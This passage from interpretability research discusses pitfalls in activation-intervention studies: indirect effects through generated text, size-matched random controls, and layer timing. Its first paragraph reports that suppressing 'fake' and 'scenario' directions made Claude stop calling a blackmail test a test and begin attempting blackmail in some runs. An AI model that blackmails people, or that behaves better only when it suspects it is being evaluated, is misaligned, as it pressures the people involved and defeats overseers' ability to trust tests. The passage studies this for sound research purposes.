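An intervention can also change a model's final decision indirectly, by changing the text it writes beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of words such as "fake" and "scenario" during the blackmail test. The share of runs in which Claude said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The reviewer pointed out that the intervention may have stopped Claude from writing that it was in a test, and that this omission may have affected its later choices. He still expected some direct effect, because Claude had never attempted blackmail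 in the original runs where it didn't mention a test.

Controls also have to match the size of the change. Minerva's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so if its states had no preferred directions, a random direction would typically account for only 1/64 of a state's length. Removing it would change the state very little, and removing the direction of an active word could have a much larger effect for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues matched sizes when comparing final answers and task scores, but not in their layer-by-layer ablations. When sizes are matched, a random control can have nearly the same effect as the chosen directions. On the 9B Gemma model, *JLence* reports that removing 40 leading J-lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing an equally large random set reduced it by 31.8%.

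Finally, a concept may be present in earlier layers than those where an intervention works. In the dog study, effects were close to zero at layers 0 and 8, grew from layer 20 and were largest at layer 24. The audio may already have produced a representation of a dog at earlier token positions, which a change to the last token would miss. The lens was also less accurate in early layers, so the direction used there may have been wrong.

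Injection provides the weakest evidence of when a concept appears, because it adds the concept whether or not the state already contained it. An effect at layer 10 would mean only that later layers can respond to the concept. Ablations and swaps depend on what is already in the state, so an effect at layer 10 suggests that some content along that direction was present by then. That content could have appeared earlier, and it could have been the general idea of an animal rather than a specific one.
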